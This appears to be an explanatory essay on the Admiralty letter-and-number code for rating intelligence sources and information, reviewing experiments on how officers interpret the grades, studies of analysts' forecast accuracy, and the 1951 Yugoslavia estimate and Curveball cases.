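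Irwin and Mandel also suggest that evaluators might favour the grade B2 because it presents the information as valuable without making them look overconfident or uncritical. Under the definitions, an evaluator should give a B2 only when the record and the other evidence call for it. Following the rules does not guarantee that a judgement is right, however. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, treats meeting the standards, being accurate and influencing a decision as three different tests, and finds none of them perfect.

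## Experiments on how officers read the ratings

The official definitions leave each officer to decide how likely a "probably true" report is. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked officers and analysts to write down their estimates, usually as a probability for a word or a grade.

### Early studies of words and grades

Only some words in the code have a fairly settled meaning. Icard summarises two early studies. In D. L. Wark's 1964 study, 90% of respondents agreed that "probably" means about 0.75, but only 53% agreed on 0.50 for "possibly". E. M. Johnson found much less agreement in a 1973 study for the US Army. His officers' figures ranged from 0.10 to 0.99 for "probable" and from 0 to 0.70 for "improbable", the label of grade 5. Icard gives Johnson's mean as 0.51 for "probable" and 0.62 for "possible". The summary may have swapped these, since "probable" would normally have the higher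 figure.

Samet describes two other studies that used the grades themselves. In 1967 T. Meeland and R. F. Rhyne asked people to compare how much confidence they would place in reports with different ratings. A B1 earned six times as much confidence as an F5, and an A alone earned as much as C, D and E together. These relative answers don't fix a probability, because a B1 and an F5 could stand for 0.90 and 0.15, or for 0.60 and 0.10.

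J. D. Baker and D. J. Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the instructors' answers. The officers' letters differed from the instructors' about 15% of the time and their numbers about 49% of the time. A flow chart that led them through the decision with simple questions made no difference. The instructors' answers were only the school's application of the definitions, so an officer who disagreed had not necessarily misjudged the report. But if the definitions determined the number, officers who had just studied them should not have disagreed with their instructors so often.

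### Thirty-seven captains

Samet wanted to know whether the fault lay in the officers or in the scales. He recruited US Army captains who had nearly finished a career course in military intelligence. Forty-nine attended both of his sessions, and he dropped 12 of them because some of their answers made no sense together. Of the 37 who were left, 16 had never used the ratings before the course, and the others had used them for between six months and four years. They filled in six paper forms:

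1. Say how adequate the rating method is for the Army's needs.
2. Fill in missing words from the definitions of the grades.
3. Read 100 pairs of reports with different ratings and choose the more likely one in each pair.
4. Estimate how likely a report with a given letter is to have a given number, and the reverse.
5. Give a probability that a report is true for each of the 25 ratings from A1 to E5.
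6. Do the same for each letter and each number on its own.

Two weeks later the officers repeated the last four forms. The experimenter left out the ratings F and 6 for the third, fifth and sixth forms because they express no judgement of quality.

The captains knew the wording of the code only moderately well. They scored 64% on the missing words, and those with experience scored 71%. They then received the manual's text and could consult it during the remaining tasks, so forgetting the definitions doesn't explain their later answers.

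For the fifth form, each captain imagined a report that the enemy would attack his camp the next day and stated the chances in 100 that the attack would come. The table gives the mean answers, along with those for single grades from the sixth form.

| Number | A | B | C | D | E | Number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
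| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Letter alone | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.18 | |

The captains' average degree of belief in an imaginary report rated B2, the rating of the bridge report, was 0.81. There was no real attack to compare this with, so a staff can't use the figure to determine how often reports rated B2 are true.

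The captains also disagreed widely, which the means do not show. For "possibly true", one captain gave 0.40 and another 0.80, and the answers for "fairly reliable" covered the same range. Across the 25 ratings, the highest and lowest answers were 0.45 apart on average. The captains agreed most about A1, where every answer lay between 0.88 and 1.00, and least about E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source. A commander who would reroute his column at a probability of 0.6 would act on a "possibly true" report from one of these officers and ignore one with the same grade from another. Since Samet had excluded the people with the most confused answers, the spread in an ordinary staff could be wider.

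The captains agreed much more about the order of the grades than about the probabilities they stood for. Samet ranked each captain's 25 answers and compared every captain's ranking with every other's. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Individual captains were also fairly consistent from one session to the next. The grades therefore worked well as a ranking but poorly for communicating probabilities.

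### The letter counts for less

Nearly all the captains gave more weight to the number than to the letter. In the table, going from a 1 to a 5 lowers the mean probability by 0.61 on average, and going from an A to an E lowers it by 0.28. Two steps down in the letter have about the same effect as one step down in the number. A3 and C2, for example, both have a mean of 0.74.

The third form, which asked for a choice instead of an estimate, confirmed this. One report said that the enemy would attack camp X and another said camp Y, and the captain chose the target he thought likelier. In every pair of reports, one had the better letter and the other the better number. Each of the ten possible pairs of letters was combined with each of the ten possible pairs of numbers, so a captain who gave both ratings equal weight would have divided his choices about evenly. The captains followed the better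 number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain followed the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

Samet also checked how well each captain's answers for single grades predicted his answers for the 25 pairs. The single-grade answers accounted for 93.1% of the variation, with the number contributing 71.3 points and the letter 21.8. The number weighed more for 33 of the 37 captains, the letter weighed more for two, and both weighed the same for the remaining two. Icard reports the same results as shares of the explained variation, 76.6% for the number and 23.4% for the letter.

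This preference is reasonable, because the captains had to judge whether a report was true, and the number is by definition a judgement about that. It is less clear how they thought the letter should change that judgement. Suppose a reader starts from even odds and treats the two grades as separate evidence, as the independence rule seems to intend. The 0.73 for a B then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and the 0.79 for a 2 to a ratio of 3.8. Together they give a probability of 0.91. The captains' mean for B2 was 0.81, hardly more than for a 2 alone, as if the 2 already included their trust in the source. But for E1 the same calculation gives 0.74, and their mean was 0.75. They seem to have taken full account of a bad source when the report was confirmed, but only slight account of a good source when the report was probable.

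### Ten captains and twenty-seven

In the fourth form, a computer fault had hidden half of each report's rating, and the captains estimated the probability that the missing half was a particular grade. Ten of them gave every grade a probability of 1/6 whatever the visible half was, so they treated a source's letter as no guide to the number of its report. The other 27 expected the halves to match. If they saw a C, for example, they thought 3 was the most likely number and gave lower probabilities to numbers further from 3.

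Samet took the majority's answers as evidence against the assumption that the two scales are independent. He wanted to replace the two-part rating, both for this reason and because the captains relied mainly on the number when they read the pair. But the answers don't show that officers break the independence rule, because the rule allows good sources to send more credible reports than bad ones. An evaluator who follows it strictly, and compares each report only with the files, will still give more 1s and 2s to reports from good sources if more of those reports are true. The 27 may have expected this.

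The ten captains' answers are also harder to defend than their agreement with the manual suggests. Independence means only that the letter makes no difference to the probability of each number, so the six numbers need not be equally common. A captain could have treated the scales as independent while expecting far more 2s than 5s.

The better evidence about the rule comes from a question at the end of the experiment. Twenty-four of the 37 participants said that they could not truly judge the source and the information independently when rating a single report. This is only their own account, but they had no obvious reason to say they ignored the manual. A 1978 study for the Army by M. S. Miron and colleagues also suggests that evaluators may use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, though not the reverse.

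On the fourth form, the 27 also read F as a bad grade, although it only marks a source that the staff has not used before. They thought a report from an F source more than twice as likely to be rated 5 as 1 (0.21 against 0.09, after Samet scaled their answers to add up to 1). They seem to have treated F as the grade below E. If readers generally do this, an F unintentionally gives a new agent a bad reputation.

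### One number for truth

Thirty-one of the 37 captains thought that difficulties with the code came mainly from officers who could not assess and interpret the ratings correctly. On average, they first rated the method slightly better than "slightly adequate", but their rating fell below that after Samet showed them how the whole group had answered. They favoured replacing the two grades with one scale by 21 to 16. Eighteen wanted that scale to have both words and numbers, 11 only numbers and eight only words.

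Samet drew several of his reasons for proposing a single numerical score from the experiment. The captains could distinguish the five grades on each scale, but neighbouring grades differed by about 0.175 on average, so people could probably make finer distinctions than the code allows. He thought readers would differ little over what "the probability is 0.70" means, whereas they differed widely over "fairly reliable". He also cited a 1970 letter in which NATO's intelligence staff argued that numbers would keep their meaning in translation and suit computers. He left open whether the scale should use probabilities or odds. Odds separate extreme cases better, since probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike but correspond to odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1.

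He warned that "formidable problems" would remain with calibration, and he doubted that evaluators could achieve it without help. He recommended training with feedback on results, and computer programs to guide them to the relevant information. He also wanted laboratory and field trials against the old system before anyone adopted the new one.

Later research supports the warning. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, reports that people's intuitive numerical probabilities are badly calibrated and too confident when compared with actual results. They may also break the rules of probability, for instance when the probabilities of the parts don't add up to that of the whole. With a score of 0.70, the commander would know exactly what the evaluator believes, but he would still need her track record to judge whether to trust it.

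### Positive, negative and neutral grades

A probability word also suggests whether to lean towards believing a claim or doubting it. An officer who says the bridge is "possibly" down draws attention to the reasons for thinking so, and one who says this is "doubtful" draws attention to the reasons against, even if both put the probability at 0.4. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun tested this in 1995 with 62 American and Norwegian students and 24 expressions. According to Icard, everyone who judged "probable" and "possible" called them positive, and everyone who judged "doubtful" and "improbable" called them negative.

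Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023; online 2022), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found the same division in the Admiralty code. On Icard's account, the mean probabilities for the number grades fall into two clearly separated groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. The letters divide in the same way between C and D. Grades 6 and F fall in the middle, so these readers treated "cannot be judged" as neutral. Samet's captains kept less closely to the definition of F, but he had asked them which grades go together, not how likely a report was to be true.

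Samet's single-grade means show the break too, though less sharply. The largest gaps between adjacent grades are 0.23 on the number scale, between 3 and 4, and 0.21 on the letter scale, between C and D. But the captains' means for 1 and 3 differ by 0.32. Readers can see grades 1, 2 and 3 as all positive and still regard them as very different probabilities, so the grouping doesn't show that officers distinguish only three grades. This weakens the case for building a classification on three groups, as Icard does.

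The direction of the words can also mislead readers where two grades overlap. Some captains gave a 4 ("doubtful") a probability above 0.60, and some gave a 3 ("possibly true") only 0.40. If one evaluator's 3 is less probable than a colleague's 4, a reader who goes by the words will put more trust in the less probable report.

### Mismatched ratings

Some ratings combine a good letter with a bad number, or the reverse. An A5, for example, means that a completely reliable source has sent an improbable report. Mandel and colleagues suggested that such ratings are harder to interpret, and tested whether people judge them less consistently. In two experiments with 57 participants in all, analysts estimated how likely information with a given rating was to be accurate, and judged nine of the ratings twice. Their two answers differed more for A5 and E1 than for ratings whose letter and number agree,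 such as A1 and E5.

Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and then with 175 members of the public. Three of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, one as its first author. Each participant saw six ratings one at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how accurate and informative such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. They later answered the same questions again, and they judged the information's trustworthiness once.

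The earlier result did not hold up. Analysts answered most consistently for the partly mismatched ratings (A3, C1, C5 and E3) and least consistently for the matched ones (A1 and E5). The public also answered most consistently for the partly mismatched ratings, and no more consistently for the matched ones than for the fully mismatched ones (A5 and E1).

Kelly and colleagues traced the difference to the earlier study's measure of error, which tends to be smaller when a person's two answers lie near 0 or 100. People give their most extreme answers to A1 and E5, so these ratings would have looked consistent even if nobody found them easier to judge. When the researchers applied their new measure to the old data, the matched ratings again had the largest error, at 0.30, compared with 0.23 for A5 and E1 and 0.20 for the partly mismatched ones.

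The new measure is biased in the opposite direction. It divides the gap between the two answers by the larger answer or by 100 minus the smaller one, whichever gives the larger error. If one analyst moves from 50 to 55 and another from 5 to 10, both have moved five points, but the first has an error of 0.10 and the second an error of 0.50. Kelly and colleagues describe this penalty on extreme answers as mild, but it is severe near the ends of the scale. The poor results for A1 and E5 may therefore be due to the new measure as much as their good results were due to the old one.

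The fairest comparison is between C3, which is matched, and A5 and E1, which are mismatched, because people tend to place all three near the middle of the scale. In the old data, C3 had an error of 0.16, A5 had 0.21 and E1 had 0.24. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, and with so few analysts it is weak evidence. Mismatched ratings may confuse people, but the experiments so far don't establish this.

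A firmer result is that analysts whose answers were inconsistent on one kind of rating tended to be inconsistent on the others, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.51. A staff might gain more from identifying its inconsistent members than from worrying about particular combinations of letter and digit.

### Do readers still put the number first?

The analysts in the 2025 study weighed the two halves of a rating much more equally than Samet's captains had. The captains gave A5 a mean of 0.38 and E1 a mean of 0.75. The analysts also thought E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, although the captains' means had differed by 0.13 and 0.15. The members of the public showed no clear preference in any of the three pairs. Mandel and colleagues had not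 found unequal weights either.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains reacted to a definite report, an attack on their camp, whereas their own participants saw only a rating. Miron's study fits this explanation. In it, 55 officers rated 40 actual messages, and credibility accounted for 57% of their judgements of quality, compared with 19% for relevance and 6% for directness.

The wording of the code may also have contributed. Samet's grade 1 was "Confirmed by other sources", while the 2025 study took its labels from NATO's 2016 procedures, in which a 1 is "Completely credible". An E source's unreliability hardly matters if other sources have confirmed its report, but a reader has more reason to ask why the source should be believed if somebody merely finds the report credible. This could explain the results for E1 and C1, but not those for C5 and E3, which do not include a 1.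 Samet also printed all 25 ratings in one grid, which makes it easy to apply the same pattern to all of them, while the later participants saw one rating at a time.

The wording of the question also matters. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave the higher score to the rating with the better letter in all three pairs. The word "trustworthy" evidently made them think of the source rather than the information. Asking readers how far they trust a report may therefore produce a different ranking from asking how likely it is to be true.

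In both groups, and for each of the four extreme ratings (A1, A5, E1 and E5), people who thought the information more likely to be accurate were also more willing to use it. No other judgement predicted this willingness as consistently. This gives some support for a single score for truth, since readers seem to want ratings in order to judge whether information is true. It is weak evidence of what analysts do with a real report, which may be urgent or the only one they have.

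Trained analysts and the public gave similar answers on the whole, so the ordinary meaning of the words probably matters more than any training in the code. Since the participants saw ratings without reports, the study can't show whether officers separate facts from interpretations.

### Probability and confidence

American analysts have to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences so that readers don't confuse the two. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments and found that readers confuse them anyway. The first experiment had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second had 624.

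Suppose that an analyst calls the destruction of the bridge "likely", and that a reader takes this as 0.70, give or take 0.10. If the analyst adds that her confidence is low, the reader should in theory keep the 0.70 and widen the range, perhaps to between 0.50 and 0.90. But among the participants, both analysts and members of the public, the confidence term affected the estimate more than the width of the range.

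Moving the estimate isn't always a mistake. A reader whose own estimate for the bridge is 0.30 has good reason to move back towards it when she learns that the analyst's 0.70 rests on very little evidence. But she would be wrong to think the analyst meant a lower figure. If she then passes on "0.60" as the analyst's view, the next reader may discount it again for the same low confidence.

The experiments also tested whether people translate the same word into probabilities consistently. Participants gave a best estimate for "likely" and "unlikely" and, separated by other tasks, the lowest and highest probabilities each word could mean. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the public gave inconsistent figures, such as a best estimate of 0.80 for "likely" and later a maximum of 0.75. No single table of equivalents could describe what the word means to these readers, because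 their interpretation changed within one session.

Printing the numbers beside the words seems to bring readers closer to the official meanings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, noted that readers often ignore official tables of equivalents, and compared four ways of presenting the American percentage ranges to 924 people online. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment that used NATO's scale and 1,202 people. They read an assessment with words alone, words and ranges, or ranges alone. Both groups that saw ranges came significantly closer to the standard than the group that saw only words.

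A staff could print a probability range beside each of the ten Admiralty grades that express a judgement, for example "probably true (70–85%)", though it should expect some resistance. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, most of the analysts agreed that numbers are more informative than words, but only about half preferred them.

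## Ratings, forecasts and two cases from intelligence practice

People in the experiments interpreted ratings that researchers had made up, but officers in the field have to produce ratings themselves, often in a hurry. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), J. D. Baker, J. M. McKendry and D. J. Mace studied how officers did this, using the messages that two US Army divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise.

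### Three-quarters of the reports were B2

Icard gives the counts for the 695 reports that carried both a letter and a number:

| Rating | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | 518 | 74.5% |
| Other matching ratings (A1, C3, D4, E5, F6) | 90 | 12.9% |
| Number worse than the letter, such as A2 or B3 | 75 | 10.8% |
| Number better than the letter, such as B1 or C2 | 12 | 1.7% |

Letter and number matched in 87% of the ratings, and the officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

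If the letter is a frequency, it describes the source and should change slowly, while the number, if it is a degree of belief about one report, should vary with what the staff knows about the subject. A usually reliable (B) patrol will sometimes report what three other patrols have seen, and sometimes something that doesn't fit anything in the files, so its reports should get 1s, 3s and 4s as well as 2s. In the exercise, at least 85% of the reports from B sources got a 2.

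Grade 1 is the most revealing because it was supposed to mean that other sources had confirmed the report. Samet puts A1 and B2 together at 80% of the ratings, which leaves about 38 reports rated A1. Even if every rating with a worse number than letter came from an A source, about a third of the A reports got a 1. At most 2% of the B reports did, which assumes that all 12 ratings with a better number than letter were B1s. Some A sources may have been easier to confirm, but a gap this wide suggests that officers treated 1 as the number that goes with A and so recorded a single judgement twice.

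The 87% still exaggerates the link between the two scales. If officers had given a B to 80% of reports and a 2 to 80%, with no connection between the two, 64% of the ratings would have been B2 anyway. Among ratings other than B2, the letter and number matched in 90 of 177, or about half.

Another possible explanation for the many B2s is that most of them were accurate. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969), a summary of the Army's research, states that spot reports nearly always come from troops in contact with the enemy and from long-range patrols. These are a staff's own soldiers, and "usually reliable" may describe most of them well. The summary also notes that exercise scenarios rarely include ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, so most of the reports may really have been probable.

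A less flattering explanation is that officers entered ratings to satisfy the paperwork. Fewer than half of the reports in the exercise had ratings, and officers left them out when they had no standard form and wrote on plain paper. The Army's new computer system rejected any message that lacked either rating. An officer who must enter both ratings to send a message has a good reason to enter B2 without much thought.

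Ringel and colleagues were testing another possibility, that officers privately judge how likely a report is to be true and then convert that judgment into a grade. An officer who gives one report a probability of 0.65 and another 0.85 might grade both 2. In a related study, students at an intelligence school sorted 12 spot reports into three sets of four by importance and agreed significantly with one another. People can therefore see differences between reports that a uniform B2 would hide, although the students were judging importance, not truth.

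If the two field ratings record a single judgement, readers may count the same evidence twice, which the independence rule is meant to prevent. Samet's captains rated a B2 report hardly more likely to be true than one marked only 2, perhaps because they read the code as their colleagues used it.

The record contains no outcomes, so it can't show whether the B2 ratings were justified. The staff could probably have recorded outcomes, because the people who run an exercise usually know where the opposing units are. If 80% of the 518 reports had proved true, the staff could have estimated how often such reports are true to within about four percentage points.

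### Canadian forecasts

Forecasters have left better records. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied a Canadian government unit whose analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa. From March 2005 to December 2011, its 15 analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts, using nine values from 0/10 to 10/10. One wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

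The researchers started with 3,881 judgements and could score fewer than half of them:

| Step | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by single analysts, with complete data | 1,514 |

Two outside experts decided what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded.

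The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the right side of one half in 94% of cases, and their average squared penalty was 0.074. A forecaster who gave the overall share of events that occurred as the probability every time would have scored 0.240. In Dawid's split, poor calibration accounts for 0.016 of the 0.074 and poor refinement for the other 0.058. Mandel and Barnes express the calibration error as a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between a stated probability and the share of events that occurred.

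Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers, which suggests that the analysts were being cautious. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they were no less underconfident.

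Mandel and Barnes then tried replacing each number with a more extreme one:

| Analyst's probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |

The typical gap fell to 4.6 points, although the researchers tested the replacement numbers on the same forecasts they had used to fit them. Mandel and Barnes ask in passing whether the new numbers are still subjective probabilities. They are not the analyst's, but her manager could adopt them as his own. He should be careful at the ends of the scale, because an analyst who writes 0.90 has left room for being wrong, and changing it to 1 makes her judgement read like a fact.

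### How good is a good score?

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) accepted the scores but questioned how to interpret them. Tetlock had found political experts to be overconfident and poorly calibrated, but many of his experts were forecasting five years ahead or more. In the Canadian set, 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year. Experts had also rated the difficulty of the questions after the outcomes were known, when an event that did not happen can seem to have been unlikely all along.

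More than half of the Canadian forecasts received a penalty of 0 or 0.01, so the rest must have averaged at least 0.14. That is about the penalty for giving a probability of 0.63 to an event that then happens, which is still respectable but much less impressive than the overall figure. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that squared penalties treat overestimates and underestimates alike. An analyst whose only mistake is about the outbreak of a world war can still have an excellent score.

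The ambiguous outcomes are another weak point. When Mandel and Barnes added them, coding an unknown outcome as 0.5, the average penalty rose only to 0.090. But this coding hides the uncertainty. It gives a forecast of 0.9 a penalty of 0.16, when the true penalty was 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes answered part of the criticism with a study of 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which they could score. The analysts in this study had used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. Calibration was again very good and the analysts were again underconfident. The researchers found no support for the idea that the forecasts were good mainly because the topics were easy. For example, the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the forecasts in general, although a key judgement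 can be important without being difficult.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a later review of about a decade of this Canadian research, is more relevant to rating schemes. It found that accuracy drops substantially if readers interpret the probability words in their own way. In the 2014 study, the unit included numerical probabilities in internal drafts but removed them from its finished reports, so the good scores measured the accuracy of probabilities that policymakers never saw.

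### The dispute over a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018) met the same problem in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, which compared forecasts from intelligence reports with those from a prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. US intelligence agencies ran one on a classified network, using points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and posted them on this market.

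The reports contained few numbers, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them. For each question, an analyst first gave her own probability and then the one she thought the report implied. She also updated both. The probabilities that analysts drew from the reports had an average error of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market, where 0 is perfect. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate. It had the benefit of later news, but its lead was largest on the questions posted soonest after the report came out, which suggests that news was not the main reason for the lead.

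Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data with squared penalties:

| Probability | Average squared penalty |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the reader thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, in the light of later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers, working alone, did about as well as the market before they opened the reports and slightly better afterwards. Mandel argued that readers who have just written down their own probability can't set it aside when they interpret a report. The readers' own probabilities had a correlation of 0.52 with those they took from the reports, so in his view the study had compared the market with five analysts rather than with the reports.

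The correlation doesn't prove this, because two well-informed people who never spoke to each other would also tend to agree about what is likely. Mandel's objection is stronger when applied to what a verbal report contains. Readers' interpretations differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, and the passages they read on those questions contained no single forecast to score. But a policymaker also has to work out a probability from the text, so the readers' errors may be a fair measure of what reports convey, even if they are weak evidence of what the authors believed.

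The errors were also in a different direction from the Canadian ones. Readers interpreted the reports as giving 24 events a probability of around 70%, but only 8 occurred. The market did no better in this range, with 4 of 15 events occurring. Applying the Canadian correction here would have changed 0.75 to 0.90, moving the forecast further from the observed frequency. Mandel and Barnes had warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

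Mandel proposed a cleaner trial, in which the market and analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use the official American terms for likelihood and others would use numbers. This would show how much of the difference between the analysts and the market comes from using words instead of numbers.

### Why source reports are harder to score

A forecast usually comes with a date, and by then the predicted event, such as an election result or the start of a war, either has or hasn't happened, often in public. A source report concerns something the other side is hiding, so nobody may ever find out whether it was true.

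The judgements that Mandel and Barnes left out illustrate the difficulty. A quarter of the original 3,881 judgements were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, and these most resemble a source report. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, which, like de Finetti's called-off bets, can be settled only if the condition is met.

The evidence used to judge whether a source report was true may also have been used to rate it. Suppose an evaluator gives a report a 1 because a second source confirms it, and the record-keeper later marks it true for the same reason. Ratings of 1 made and checked this way would look accurate even if the same decoy had fooled both sources. A forecaster's score doesn't have this problem because she can't see the outcome in advance.

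Finally, a numerical forecast can be scored directly, whereas a B2 rating must first be converted into a probability, and the person who converts it may affect the score as much as the evaluator did. Source reports could still be scored, but the staff would have to state a probability for each one and assign someone to find out what happened, for some reports chosen at random as well as for those that are easy to check.

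### "A serious possibility"

On 20 March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate about a possible invasion of Yugoslavia, which had broken with the Soviet Union. They thought it impossible to determine what the Kremlin was likely to do, but believed that the military and propaganda preparations of the Soviet satellite states made an attack in 1951 "a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent was a member of the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the wording. A few days later, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the wording was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, whose answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20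 in favour.

If Kent and the other Board members had stated their degrees of belief, the State Department would have known what Kent meant, and the Board would have learned earlier that its members disagreed. They had all accepted a phrase that concealed this disagreement, which was itself useful information. It is less clear what the Board should then have published, since a degree of belief belongs to a person and the members did not share one. "Our estimates range from 20% to 80%" would have been honest, and a reader could have asked the members at each end for their reasons.

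Counting past cases would not have helped much. There was no series of Soviet decisions about Yugoslavia to take a frequency from, and a wider class, such as all threatened invasions, would have raised the usual question of which cases to include.

Nor was the problem a failure to separate fact from judgement, since NIE-29 said "we believe" and nobody could have taken the attack for a fact. The agencies reviewed their conclusion six weeks later, and the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) lists twelve developments separately from the conclusions, including new Soviet equipment and Bulgarian divisions near the border. Some of these were themselves interpretations, such as a suggestion that food shortages might point to stockpiling. The agencies concluded that the developments gave "added emphasis" to the serious possibility of an attack, again without giving odds. A reader who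 had started at 0.2 and another who had started at 0.8 could both have accepted that conclusion.

No attack came in 1951. De Finetti's squared penalty would have been 0.04 for the most doubtful member's estimate of 0.2, about 0.42 for Kent's 0.65 and 0.64 for the most worried member's 0.8. A single outcome isn't enough to show that the most doubtful member had judged best. The case shows that people who have argued over a text together can read it very differently, but not how often this happens. Kent was also writing from memory 13 years later.

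The CIA's survey *Def of Estimative Expressions* gives some idea of how common the problem is. The most frequent odds for "serious possibility" were 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, and only about half of each group agreed on a figure to within 10 points. The policy staff took the phrase to be stronger than the analysts did, the reverse of what happened in 1951, so a writer can't correct for the misunderstanding by always choosing a stronger word or always choosing a weaker one.

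Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each of five expressions a range, with "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12. His 65% would have been "probable" on this chart, and his most doubtful colleague's 20% would have been "probably not". He reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important matters on which the evidence didn't justify odds. De Finetti would not have accepted this category, because anyone who has to act on the matter reveals some degree of belief. The category is closer to Dempster–Shafer theory, in which an analyst can give a statement a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

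Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought his precision was bogus, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He admitted that those who preferred odds were not consistent either, and gave the letter-and-number code as an example.

### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. His claims were clear, unlike the wording in the 1951 case, but they had no sound basis. Between 2000 and 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, although American officers had almost no direct contact with him. American agencies stated in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological agents. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found none, and in 2004 the agencies withdrew his reports as fabricated.

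In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the claim about mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on this one man. Analysts had trusted him partly because his accounts were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq. In the terms of the Admiralty code, they had rated the source higher because of what he reported, then used that rating to support his reports. NATO's independence rule is meant to prevent this circular reasoning.

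The source's track record would have been more informative than his many reports. An engineer who had never seen a mobile laboratory would have known many of the details that could be checked, such as the existence of a particular site, so confirming them was weak evidence that the laboratories existed. Satellite photographs contradicted one important detail, showing a wall where he had described trucks driving in and out, but analysts explained the wall as Iraqi deception. Staff keeping a record of his accuracy would have had to count this as a false report or write down why they had not.

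If analysts had been asked how probable it was that the laboratories existed, those who were convinced would probably have written 0.9 or more, and a reader would have taken this as a sign of strong evidence. Asking them for the probability that he was making it up would have been more useful. Suppose an analyst had given the laboratories a 0.5 probability of existing before hearing from him, and a 0.2 probability to his being a fabricator who would have told the same story either way. As with a source under enemy control, this suspicion limits how far his reports can raise the probability that the laboratories exist. If he was certain to be right when honest, his first report raises it to 0.83, and further reports leave it there because a fabricator could send just as many. With a 0.4 probability of fabrication, the limit is 0.71.

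Clearly separating fact from judgement would have made the most difference to readers outside the agencies. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council and said he was giving it "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". The fact was that a man in Germany had described such laboratories, and the conclusion that they existed assumed he was honest. If Powell had said that American officers had hardly been able to question his main witness, the Council would have known how much the conclusion depended on that assumption. This might not have changed anyone's decision about the war, because the case for it did not rest on the laboratories alone.

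Some CIA officers had doubted Curveball before the war, but his case does not show that the agencies should always have listened to the doubters. Commissions investigate failures, so a lone source whom nobody could question, and who turned out to be right despite similar doubts, is unlikely to become the subject of a public inquiry. To find out how much such sources deserve to be trusted, a staff would have to review all of them, including the ones nobody has had reason to remember.
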